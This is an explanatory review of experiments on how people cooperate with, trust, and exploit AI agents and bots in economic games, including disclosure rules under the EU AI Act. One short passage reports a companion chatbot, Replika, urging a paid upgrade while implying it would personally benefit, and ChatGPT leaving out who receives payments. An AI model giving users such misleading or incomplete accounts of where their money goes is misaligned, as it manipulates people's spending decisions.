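It is hard to tell from repeated games why people penalise bots, because each move is also a response to earlier moves and an attempt to influence later ones. Karpus and colleagues therefore ran nine experiments, with 1,975 participants in total, in which each person played a game only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, and as second movers in the trust game, people exploited an AI that they expected to cooperate. Two other choices in the same experiments test distrust more directly.

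In the trust game, the first mover could end the game with 30 points for each player, or leave the decision to the second mover for a chance at 70 points and the risk of getting none. Leaving the decision to the partner earns more on average only if the chance of a fair response is more than about 43%. 78% of first movers took the risk with an AI and 74% with a human, although anyone who seriously distrusted AI should have taken the safe 30 points.

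The other test is the game of chicken, in which distrust should have the opposite effect from the one it has in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 points and the cooperator got 20. A player who expects the partner to defect therefore does better by cooperating, which earns 20 points instead of none. People cooperated less with an AI (56%) than with a human (69%), although they should have cooperated more with the AI if they thought it was more selfish. About as many people predicted cooperation from the AI (70%) as from the human (67%).

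Greater distrust of AI would lower cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and raise it in chicken, whereas greater willingness to exploit AI would lower it in both. Cooperation fell in both games. This could still be because people expected AI to be more selfish than humans in the prisoner's dilemma and more generous in chicken, but their predictions for AI and human partners did not differ significantly in either game.

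In Karpus and colleagues' reciprocity game, the same people showed both attitudes. The opening move makes sense only if the player expects the partner to be kind, and 91% of players made it with an AI, compared with 86% with a human. When the AI was then kind, most of these players kept everything for themselves. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe such reciprocity as an unequal obligation, in which people may count on a machine to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return.

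The machine penalty differs from ordinary prejudice against outsiders. Earlier research that Karpus and colleagues cite found that people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them. The participants in these games expected about as much cooperation from AI as from people.

Even when people cooperated as often with an AI as with a human, those who cooperated with the AI more often cited their own interest, while those who cooperated with the human more often cited mutual benefit. Equal cooperation rates in a game where cooperation is profitable therefore don't show that people feel the same about both partners.

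Describing the AI as a system meant to reason much as people do could have affected these results. In further rounds of the trust game and chicken, half of the participants read nothing about its reasoning, and the other half read that it earned money for an institution. Both groups still exploited the AI in the trust game. They cooperated more in chicken than before, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution and willingness to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

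Karpus and colleagues warn that people could find it easier to exploit AI if companies and lawmakers publicise that it is benevolent by default. Their experiments did not test such an announcement, but it could do little to reduce distrust among people who already expect AI to cooperate.

### Players in Japan

The penalty may depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with how the 604 Americans in the earlier study had played them.

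| Share who cooperated | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust game, first movers | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second movers | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, everyone | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, those who expected cooperation | 71% | 54% | 73% | 70% |

The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit AI too, though possibly less than Americans. They found no significant exploitation in either game and concluded that it was absent in Japan. The results from the prisoner's dilemma support this conclusion fairly well. The trust game is less clear, because second movers in Japan cooperated ten percentage points less with an AI than with a human, and the margin of error ranges from slightly more cooperation with the AI to much less. The data better support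 the weaker conclusion that people in Japan exploit AI less than Americans do. The difference between the countries was significant for second movers in the trust game and for the two games combined, but not for the prisoner's dilemma alone.

People in Japan and the United States differed in their feelings as well as their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had taken advantage of a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. People in Japan had similar emotional reactions to exploiting an AI and exploiting a human. This fits the suggestion that guilt holds people back from exploitation, although participants reported their guilt only after they had seen the outcome.

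Karpus, Shirai and colleagues mention a Japanese tradition of attributing souls to objects, which might explain the result. They also mention a review of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan and Korea view robots less favourably than people in several Western countries do, which would count against that explanation.

The translation may also have contributed. The English instructions described the AI as "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", while the Japanese verb, *ki ni suru*, can mean that it minds or cares about them. The Japanese text also said that the player and the AI could each earn "bonuses", where the English text said "points". Readers in Japan may therefore have thought the AI had more at stake. The researchers checked key passages by translating them back into English with Google Translate, which might miss such shades of meaning.

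### One bot among three people

A label may matter less when the machine is only one member of a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut analysed the choices of 236 people in a public goods experiment with three people and one bot in each group (*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*). Each could contribute up to 100 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5. Participants saw the group's total contribution after each round, but not each member's contribution.

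Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and declined to between 30 and 40, whichever label the bot had. On average, people in groups with an "AI" contributed 0.4 tokens less than people in groups with a fourth "human". This difference was not significant, and a further test ruled out an effect larger than five tokens in either direction, though Mutzner and colleagues had not set this limit before the experiment. The label also had no detectable effect on how participants then played a single prisoner's dilemma with another member of their group.

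This is good evidence that adding one declared machine need not harm cooperation in a group, but weaker evidence of how people feel towards the machine. Contributions were much the same whether the bot put in all its tokens or none, and people who barely reacted to the bot's behaviour are unlikely to have reacted to its label. Each contributed token also returned 0.375 tokens to every member, so even someone who put no value on the bot's earnings helped two other humans by contributing.

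Mutzner and colleagues say their result is limited in a similar way, because a group total combines the bot's contribution with those of two people and doesn't show who contributed what. They contrast their result with that of Makovi and colleagues, who found a machine penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines. Doubts about the set-up don't seem to explain the difference. About 19% of Mutzner and colleagues' participants said they doubted the description of their group, but the label still had no significant effect when the researchers excluded them.

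### The average over many experiments

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes the penalty as widely documented in games played for money, but pooled results are more mixed. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with a human or a machine that performed equally well. It reports each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual responses. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

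| Type of behaviour | Studies | Difference for machines (g) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in a dictator game | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trusting behaviour, such as taking a risk on the partner | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

People were much less generous to machines than to humans, but trusted them about as much. Their strategic choices differed only slightly (g = −0.09), and the difference was not significant. When about half of people cooperate, an effect of that size corresponds to about four percentage points. The ten-point penalty that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found and the 13-point gap among Americans in the one-round prisoner's dilemma are both larger than this average. However, the strategic category mixes several kinds of decision, so it doesn't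 measure cooperation alone.

The contrast between generosity and trust agrees with the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. People will rely on a machine when it suits them, but they give up less for its benefit. They may do so because a gift to a machine may benefit nobody, rather than because they are callous towards machines. Von Schenk and colleagues found that most experiments don't tell participants who gets the machine's money. The pooled figure therefore can't separate how much the partner being a machine reduces generosity from how much the lack of a human recipient does.

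Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found no study of generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the machines in their sample followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning or had a person secretly operating them. The participants came mainly from Western countries, which matters given the results from Japan. The averages cover only encounters between two parties, so they don't conflict with Mutzner and colleagues, who found no label effect in groups.

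### What European law requires

In the European Union, designers are no longer entirely free to choose whether to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. As the lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna explain, it requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that users clearly learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious.

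The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, has caused some confusion about whether the duty is in force. It postponed several other parts of the Act, but not this duty. The extra time it allowed under Article 50 was for marking AI-generated content. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so that period has also ended.

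Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but not what the system is built to pursue or who profits from it. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the article's other subjects as synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. The closest the article comes to requiring more is its rule that organisations using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform people of the system's operation. A company whose bot bargains for the highest price therefore has the same disclosure duty as one whose bot looks for a fair split.

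## Telling people who receives the bot's money

Most experiments with machine partners do not disclose to participants who receives the machine's money, a fact the EU's disclosure rule also leaves out. The other experiments differ on who receives it, if anyone. A participant who withholds money from a machine may therefore be depriving a person in one study and no one in another, although both studies report the result as cooperation with machines. If people care about this difference, some of the conflicting findings on the machine penalty may come from differences in the instructions.

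### Six versions of the same choices

Von Schenk and colleagues tested this with 1,198 people in the United States. Of these, 899 made the main decisions, and the rest served as partners or recipients. Each decision maker chose between two ways to divide money in each of 30 pairs. In every pair, one division was better for the decision maker. The computer then picked one of the 30 choices at random and paid it out.

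About a third of the decision makers played a dictator game. The others moved second in a reciprocity game, in which the partner could either impose a third division or let the decision maker choose between the other two. Leaving the choice to the decision maker was kind if the third division would have paid the partner more and the decision maker less, and unkind if it would have done the reverse.

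Six groups of about 150 people faced these choices, each with a different partner or a different account of where the partner's money went.

| Partner | Who gets the partner's money | Generous choices | Weight on the partner's payoff when ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | The partner | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
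| Machine | No information | 14.5% | About zero |
| Machine | The machine "keeps" it | 13.4% | About zero |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% | About zero |

Here the machine stays the same while the recipient changes, which allows a comparison that Shen and colleagues' experiment with declared bots did not. Generous choices were 20.6 percentage points less common with a machine that earned for nobody than with a human. About 5.6 points of that difference come from putting a machine between the decision maker and the person who gets the money, and the other 15 come from removing that person.

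The percentages combine both games. In the dictator game alone, people were almost twice as willing to share when another participant got the machine's money as when they had no information about who got it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*.

It made no significant difference whether the money went to the programmer, who had worked on the machine, or to a participant who had done nothing for it. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people may think less about who deserves the money when a machine is between them and the recipient. Alternatively, the decision makers may have favoured someone from their own online platform enough to offset the programmer's stronger claim to the money.

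The beneficiary mattered only when the decision maker was ahead. People who were behind put a weight close to zero on the partner's payoff, whether the partner was a human (−0.07) or a machine (between −0.12 and 0.04). Naming a beneficiary should therefore reduce exploitation in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who exploits a cooperator finishes ahead. It should do little to reassure a player who expects the machine to defect, since cooperating would then leave that player behind.

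People's response to kindness also depended on who received the machine's money. A kind first move by a human raised the weight people put on that person's payoff by 0.13, and people responded similarly to machines that earned for a human. When no human benefited, the effect was roughly zero. People also put slightly more weight on the payoffs of unkind humans (0.10), so they were not punishing unkindness, and it was mostly goodwill that disappeared without a human beneficiary. Von Schenk and colleagues nonetheless conclude that both rewards for kindness and punishment for unkindness disappear in this case.

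People differed widely, although the average weight was zero. When the researchers sorted decision makers into types, 73% of those with a human partner disliked being ahead and returned kindness, while 11% were "spiteful", meaning they strongly preferred to be ahead. With a machine that earned for nobody, 55% were spiteful. The label fits their choices better than their motives, because nobody loses money when such a machine earns less.

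The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the giving to machines is a mistake. When the generous choice would have reduced the two players' combined payoff and no human received the machine's money, only 3–5% of people made that choice. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute these choices mostly to confusion or a wish to impress the experimenter. The rate is far below the estimates of confusion from public goods games.

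### What people assume when nobody tells them

People who were told nothing about the machine's earnings were about as generous as those who were told that the machine kept its earnings. After the game, von Schenk and colleagues asked the first group in an open question where they thought the money went. The most common answer, given by 41.9%, was that nobody got it. Only 3.8% thought that the experimenter kept it.

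The first answer is convenient for someone who has just kept most of the money. To find out whether players believed it for that reason, the researchers recruited another 150 people, who read the same instructions but made no decisions about money. Only 18.2% of these readers thought nobody got the machine's earnings, and 21.4% thought the experimenter kept them. Both differences from the players were statistically significant. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players form self-serving beliefs, because selfishness is easier to justify when no human loses by it.

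However, "nobody" and "the experimenter" can describe the same outcome, since money that an experimenter doesn't pay out normally stays in the research budget. Together, they make up 45.7% of the players' answers and 39.6% of the readers'. So the main difference is that players said "nobody" where readers said "the experimenter". That could still be self-serving, because a player may prefer the answer that doesn't mention a person. But it is weaker evidence that the players held different beliefs about what would happen to the money.

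It is also unclear whether the belief came before the selfish choices. The players answered after 30 decisions, so some may have been selfish first and found the excuse later. Asking some players before their first decision would have shown which came first. And a different research assistant sorted the answers in each study, which could account for part of the gap.

People who are told nothing about a machine's earnings behave much as if no human received them. Participants in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment were also told nothing about the earnings of the bot, S++, and they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they knew it was a bot. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that naming a human beneficiary might recover some of the lost cooperation.

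Commercial chatbots can be just as unclear about who receives the money. Von Schenk and colleagues asked Replika, a companion app, whether to buy its premium version. The reply encouraged the purchase and indicated that the chatbot would personally benefit. ChatGPT's reply to the same question said that payments did not benefit the chatbot personally, but left out that they went to its maker, OpenAI.

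### Exploiting a machine that plays for a person

People sometimes exploit a bot even when its money goes to a human. In laboratory games that Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues ran in Spain, people were more likely to exploit a bot playing for a human than to exploit a human partner. They cooperated less with the bot than with a human only when the game lasted several rounds.

This is compatible with the finding that a beneficiary makes people more generous, because the two studies make different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people were much more generous to a machine with a beneficiary than to one that earned for nobody, though generosity was still lower for the machine with a beneficiary (24%) than for a human (30%). Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared the agent only with a human partner, so their experiment can't show whether people would have exploited the agent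 even more if nobody had received its earnings.

The choice of game may explain why the gap appeared only in repeated play. Take the payoffs from the first section, where mutual cooperation pays 90 points each and a lone defector gets 120 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player who is sure that the partner will cooperate values cooperation at 90. The same player values defection at

120(1 − r),

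where r is the weight on the partner's payoff when ahead. With a human partner, r is 0.35 and defection is worth only 78, so the player cooperates. With a machine that earns for a person, r is about 0.25 and defection is worth 90, exactly as much as cooperation. A player who is sure that the partner will defect would defect on either of them.

So putting less weight on the machine's payoff changes people's behaviour only if they expect the machine to cooperate. In a single round with a stranger, many people may not expect cooperation. Over several rounds, a partner can earn a reputation for cooperating, which lets more people knowingly exploit it. This would produce the pattern that Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found. But Karpus and colleagues found a gap of 13 percentage points among Americans in a single round, so the difference can also appear in single-round games.

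In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players might also forget that someone else will collect the agent's points. They have to keep track of the agent's last move and think about its next one, whereas the decision makers in von Schenk and colleagues' study only had to divide money. A recent bargaining experiment offers some evidence on whether players forget, because its players learned about the beneficiary only indirectly and then bargained for ten rounds.

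### Bargaining with a language model

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka to divide 100 points with either another participant or OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4. The first player proposes a division, which the second player can accept or answer with a counteroffer. The first player can then accept the counteroffer or make a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

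Each refusal shrinks the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%. Two purely selfish players would settle at once on a very uneven division. In the last stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36. To prevent this, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the middle stage, when they would also be worth 36 to the first player. The second player would keep 40, worth only 16. The first player can therefore offer just 16 at the start.

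Each of the three treatments had 26 participants. In one, people bargained with each other. In another, they bargained with the AI and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's payment. In the third, each participant had an even chance of being paid according to their own points or those of an AI that had bargained with someone else. Fu and colleagues did not want to prompt generosity, so they left participants to infer from this rule that the AI's points might go to another participant.

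| | Human partner | AI, nobody paid | AI, another participant may be paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits, out of 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People were much more willing to accept an uneven offer from the AI when told that another participant might receive its points, but they were no more generous in their own opening offers. The AI offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. Refusing 40 points can't earn the second player any more, since even the full 100 would be worth only 40 after the delay, so people who refuse are mostly giving up money to punish an unfair offer. They refused 18 of the AI's 130 opening offers when nobody received its points, but only 3 of 130 when another participant might.

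Self-interest doesn't easily explain this change. In the treatment with a beneficiary, people's own points counted only half the time, so they lost less on average by refusing, and refusals should have become more common. Everyone also had to pass a quiz before playing, which explained that any AI's points they received would come from an AI matched with someone else, so they had little reason to think they might gain from their own AI opponent's points by accepting.

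The sample is small, but the difference remained significant after Fu and colleagues accounted for each person making several decisions. It also held in the last five rounds, so people don't seem to have forgotten the beneficiary as they played. However, they faced a new opponent in each round and had to remember the beneficiary only when deciding on an offer, which is easier than remembering it throughout a long prisoner's dilemma.

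Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position explains why the opening offers did not change. The AI's behaviour supports this. When the researchers put each possible offer to the AI 100 times, it accepted 30 points 62% of the time, 34 points 84% of the time and 38 points 98% of the time. After a refusal, it usually offered 60 points, which by then were worth 36 to the first player. On these figures, a first player would earn about 57 points on average by offering 30, and just over 61 by offering 34 or 38. A selfish player who knew how the AI behaved might therefore offer 38 points, which was the average offer people made. Participants did not have these figures, but offers of this size are not evidence of concern for the AI or the person behind it.

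The indirect wording may have weakened the effect too. Most participants understood the payment rule, but many said it had not strongly influenced their decisions. Fu and colleagues cite a one-round ultimatum experiment by Ozkes and colleagues (2024), which found that people were more willing to give up a higher payoff when an algorithm's earnings went to a human.

### Trusting a robot without owing it anything

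Giving a robot a human beneficiary made no detectable difference to how much people invested with it in a trust game. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, gave investors $10 each and tripled whatever they sent to a trustee. The trustee was a person, a robot whose earnings went to nobody, or a robot whose earnings went to a participant with no say in the game. The investors knew that the robots were programs that chose each return at random from the amounts human trustees had returned for the same investment.

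The 387 participants, mostly undergraduates, also rated their emotions after the game. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the amount and the emotion were perfectly related, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| | Human trustee | Robot, no beneficiary | Robot, human beneficiary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average investment | $6.01 | $6.11 | $6.18 |
| Investor's average earnings | $10.14 | $9.79 | $10.40 |
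| Investment and the investor's guilt | −0.54 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Investment and the investor's pride | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Net return and the investor's gratitude | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Net loss and the investor's anger | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

If people invested partly out of generosity, they should have sent less to a robot whose earnings went to nobody. They didn't, although a difference of up to about a dollar could have gone undetected in groups of this size. Investors earned roughly $10 on average, so investing brought them little or no profit. Schniter and colleagues had predicted equal investment, because every version of the game gave investors a chance to earn money and to learn how trustworthy other people were. Investors could learn this from these robots because the robots copied real people's decisions, but they might not be able to learn it from a machine with its own way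 of playing.

The beneficiary did affect how investors felt about their own decisions. Those who invested little felt guiltier if this deprived a person of money, but not if it deprived only a robot. Average guilt was low in every version, between 1.3 and 1.5 on a five-point scale. Investors felt more grateful for a good return to a human trustee than to either robot, presumably because the person who benefited from the robot's decisions had not made them.

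Schniter and colleagues expect these emotions to matter more when the same partners meet again. People may build stronger partnerships with humans who reliably return money than with robots that do, because they feel more grateful to the humans. They may also be more patient with unreliable robots than with unreliable humans, because robots make them less angry. The experiment had only one round, so it did not test either prediction.

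A second mover in a trust game has no such selfish reason to send money. *In bot we trust?* (2023), a study of 539 people from the London School of Economics, found that second movers returned less when a bot had sent them money than when a human had. Honest and humble people returned more to both, but neither personality nor attitudes to AI explained the gap. Having a human receive the bot's money should therefore matter more to people deciding how much to return than to those deciding how much to invest. Von Schenk and colleagues' reciprocity game supports this, since people reciprocated a machine's kindness only if a human received its money.

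### Robots that can supposedly feel pain

People might also care about a machine for its own sake if they thought it could suffer. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, distinguish experience (the capacity to feel) from agency (the capacity to plan and act). They expected people to give more to a robot that seemed to have experience and to trust one that seemed to have agency.

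In one experiment, 730 people played a dictator game and a trust game with robots whose pictures ranged from very machine-like to very human-like. In the dictator game, people gave more to robots that seemed more able to feel. Gifts to the most human-like robots averaged over 20%, about what dictators give to humans. In the trust game, the amounts depended on perceived agency, the ability to plan and act. But the pictures also differed in other ways, such as attractiveness, which could have affected both the gifts and the impressions.

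The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 150 new participants and changed only the text. One sentence said the robot was either capable or not capable of "feeling pain", and another said it was either capable or not capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control". In the dictator game, participants gave more to robots that could supposedly feel pain, whether or not they could plan. In the trust game, they sent more to robots that could supposedly plan, whether or not they could feel pain. The researchers used two different pictures, and the choice of picture no longer had a significant effect.

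These results fit the distinction between caring about a partner's payoff and expecting it to cooperate. Describing the robot as able to feel pain seems to have made people value its payoff more, and describing it as able to plan seems to have made them expect a higher return. As in Schniter and colleagues' experiment, people did not invest more in the trust game when the robot's side had more at stake, even though the money would have gone to a robot that could supposedly suffer.

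It is less clear why people gave money to a robot. The sentence about pain did not explain how money would help a robot that felt it. Some participants may have cared about the robot, while others may have taken the sentence as a hint that the experimenters wanted them to be generous. Oudah and colleagues recommend that designers emphasise a machine's apparent capacity to feel, for example with facial expressions, when they need people to treat it generously. A company that names the real recipient of its bot's earnings gives customers a true reason to care, whereas an expressive face could lead them to believe the machine has feelings when it may not.

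## Telling people what the bot is built to pursue

People who know who receives a bot's money have a reason to care about its earnings, but they learn little about how it will play. Knowing its objective might help them predict that better. To measure the effect of disclosing the objective, researchers would need to use a bot that plays the same way with everyone and tell only some participants that it does not aim to maximise its own payoff. No experiment appears to have done this. Existing studies either change the bot's behaviour along with its description or never describe a bot whose objective includes anyone else's earnings.

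The closest evidence comes from a bargaining experiment, *Ultimatum bargaining*, in which Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) had people play the ultimatum game with algorithms. They described an algorithm as mimicking human behaviour or as optimising its gains, or gave no explanation. People generally behaved the same way in all three cases, and much as they did with human opponents. Proposers, at least, had a reason to offer the optimiser less, because it ought to accept any positive offer, while an algorithm that mimics people ought to refuse low ones. Perhaps few proposers thought this through. Ozkes and colleagues did not describe any algorithm as generous, so their result doesn't show that such a description would also fail to change behaviour.

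Researchers can also describe what kind of thing the machine is without stating its goal. In the first experiment of *Predicting the Machine*, 794 people played a repeated public goods game. They responded less to prosocial norms when the other players were AI, and they were worse at predicting what AI players would do. In the second, with 314 people, describing the AI as intentional rather than mechanistic made predictions much more accurate and narrowed the gap in cooperation between AI and human partners. The description changed what people expected at the start, but not how they learned from each round's result. This suggests that a few words about a machine can affect cooperation by changing what people expect it to do next. However, calling a machine intentional doesn't tell people what it intends, and it could just as well be trying to maximise its own payoff.

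### People, imitators and profit maximisers

The experiment by Blonski and colleagues is the most informative about disclosed objectives in repeated play. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game continued. Participants knew the chance that it would, called the continuation probability, which was 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85. Each participant played ten games against different opponents, all of the same disclosed kind: a person, the imitator or the profit maximiser.

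The table gives the share of games in which participants cooperated on their first move. It leaves out the first three games, which the researchers treated as practice.

| Continuation probability | Average length of a game | With a person | With the imitator | With the profit maximiser | The profit maximiser's own opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.7 rounds | 41% | 26% | 10% | Always defected |
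| 0.55 | 2.2 rounds | 53% | 30% | 8% | Always defected |
| 0.85 | 6.7 rounds | 77% | 65% | 57% | Always cooperated |

The comparison between people and the imitator is the cleaner one, because the imitator cooperated about as often as people did. Participants still opened with cooperation 11 to 23 percentage points less often with the imitator than with people. Evidently, knowing that a machine copies people doesn't lead participants to treat it like a person. They also took advantage of it in the shorter games. At a continuation probability of 0.4, participants earned about 60 points a round, while the imitator earned 46.

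The comparison between the two algorithms is harder to interpret. In the shorter games the profit maximiser never opened with cooperation, so anyone who played against it a few times would have learned to defect, whatever the instructions had said about its goal.

Opening moves in the first game avoid this problem, because participants had only the description to guide them. More than half of them cooperated with each type of opponent. Blonski and colleagues don't report a test on the first game alone, but they fitted a straight line to the opening moves across all ten games, pooling the three continuation probabilities. The fitted cooperation rates for the first game are about 68% with people, 55% with the imitator and 46% with the profit maximiser, falling to 52%, 34% and 16% by the tenth.

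So the gap in cooperation between the algorithms was about nine points at the start and 18 at the end. I would not rely heavily on the nine-point figure, because the fitted straight line is wrong for the profit maximiser at the start. Cooperation with it was actually above 50% in the first game and then dropped sharply. The effect of the description alone may well have been smaller than nine points.

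The games with a continuation probability of 0.85 suggest the opposite. The profit maximiser always opened with cooperation in these games, which should have encouraged people to do the same, yet only 57% of their openings were cooperative. Blonski and colleagues conclude that the fact that it was an algorithm discouraged cooperation more than its behaviour encouraged it. The earnings suggest that participants' behaviour was less like distrust. Participants averaged 87 points a round against the profit maximiser, which averaged 56. When only one side defects, it earns 120 points more than the other, so an average gap of 31 means that participants defected while the algorithm cooperated in at least 26% of rounds. The same calculation gives a net figure of about 2% for the imitator.

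The profit maximiser was thus easy to exploit. It had been trained against the imitator and earned the most by cooperating with it, even though the imitator earned more than it did. Participants earned 87 points a round against the profit maximiser, compared with 70 against one another. In the short games they earned only about 37. "Profit-maximising" described the algorithm accurately in both cases but was a poor guide to what a partner would earn.

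People have some grounds for expecting little cooperation from such an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas played between people with the same games played between learning algorithms. With the standard settings, the algorithms cooperated less than people in all twelve versions of the game, and significantly less in eight.

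### When cooperation pays

Whether a selfish player should cooperate depends on what the bot does after a defection. Suppose that it plays grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until the player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Write δ for the continuation probability. With the payoffs used by Blonski and colleagues, a player who always cooperates earns 90 points a round, for an expected total of

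90 + 90δ + 90δ² + … = 90 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects from the start earns 120 points once and 40 in every later round:

120 + 40δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation earns at least as much when 90 ≥ 120 − 80δ, or

δ ≥ 30/80 = 0.375.

The threshold is still 0.375 if the bot plays tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the player's previous move. A player who defects for good earns the same as against grim trigger. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 30 points in that round but loses 90 in the next, when the bot retaliates. This is worthwhile only if δ is below a third, so it doesn't change the threshold.

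All three continuation probabilities in the experiment were above 0.375, so cooperation would have paid against an opponent known to play either rule. But participants didn't know the rule. Suppose that a player thinks the opponent plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. Opening with cooperation against a constant defector loses 40 points in the first round. Against grim trigger, it gains (80δ − 30) / (1 − δ) over the whole game. Cooperation is worth the risk if

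q ≥ 4(1 − δ) / (1 + 4δ).

For a player who gives the two possibilities equal odds, this means a δ of at least 7/12, or about 0.58. Blonski and colleagues use this risk-adjusted threshold to predict when cooperation will become established. At a δ of 0.4, a selfish player would have to be 92% sure of facing grim trigger before cooperating. At 0.55 the figure is 56%, and at 0.85 it is 14%.

The profit maximiser behaved as the threshold of 7/12 predicts, although nobody had built the theory into it. It opened with defection when the continuation probability was below the threshold and with cooperation when it was above. But the experiment tested only one continuation probability above 7/12, and any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit the results equally well.

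Now suppose the player knows the bot will always cooperate. Defecting earns the player 120 points a round and cooperating earns 90, whatever the continuation probability δ. A player who cooperates throughout the game therefore gives up 30 / (1 − δ) points on average, which is 50 points when δ is 0.4 and 200 when it is 0.85. This loss grows with the expected length of the game, whereas a longer game gives the player more reason to cooperate with a bot that retaliates. Only concern for the bot's payoff, or for whoever receives it, could make up for the loss. When Shen and colleagues told students that their partner would always cooperate, most of them defected.

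A player who knows that a bot's objective is selfless still can't tell which of these bots it is. If a bot is built to maximise joint earnings, its cooperation raises the joint total from 120 to 180 points when the player cooperates, and from 80 to 120 when the player defects. A bot that considers only the current round will therefore always cooperate, and a selfish player should always defect on it. A bot that also considers later rounds might retaliate, giving up 40 joint points in one round to gain 60 in every later round if the player returns to cooperation.

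Someone told only that the bot "wants the best for both of you" can't tell whether it will keep cooperating if they defect. If they assume it will, the announcement gives them a better reason to defect than they had before. Announcing that the bot will stop cooperating with anyone who defects gives even a selfish person a reason to cooperate, and this works just as well when the bot is built to maximise its own payoff.

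### Robots that follow a known rule

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) tested how people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that they know follows grim trigger. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz, which partly covered this rule, before they could start. In each round, the screen also showed the move the computer was about to make. By contrast, participants in the experiment by Blonski and colleagues knew the algorithm's goal but had to guess its moves.

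Mutual cooperation earned each side 75 points and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector earned 120 and a lone cooperator 15. The same calculation as above gives a threshold of 0.5 for the continuation probability. A player who wants to earn the most should always cooperate when the probability is higher and always defect when it is lower. The player does not have to guess anything about the opponent and has little reason to be kind to it.

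The researchers recruited 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7.

| | Students | Online workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened with cooperation, continuation probability 0.1 | 9.5% | 25.5% |
| Opened with cooperation, continuation probability 0.7 | 76.3% | 73.8% |
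| Made the best choice in all 48 rounds | 2% | 0.7% |
| Cooperated at least once after having defected in the same game | 52% | 54% |
| Switched at least once from cooperation to lasting defection | 78% | 69% |

The students clearly responded to the incentive, with cooperation rising by 67 percentage points between the lowest and the highest continuation probability. Duffy and colleagues calculate from earlier experiments between people that it would rise by about 10 points among beginners and 47 among players who had already played 25 games. Knowing the bot's rule seems to make people pay more attention to how long the game is likely to last, presumably because they no longer have to worry about what their partner will do.

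They didn't follow the theory closely, though. At a continuation probability of 0.4, where defection is the better choice, more than half of both groups opened with cooperation. This mistake lost them little, since always cooperating brings an expected 125 points and defecting 140, a difference worth 15 cents if the computer picked that game for payment. At 0.1, where the difference is 40 points, far fewer people made the mistake. But the size of the loss can't be the whole explanation, because at 0.7 it is larger still (60 points) and about a quarter of people chose wrongly.

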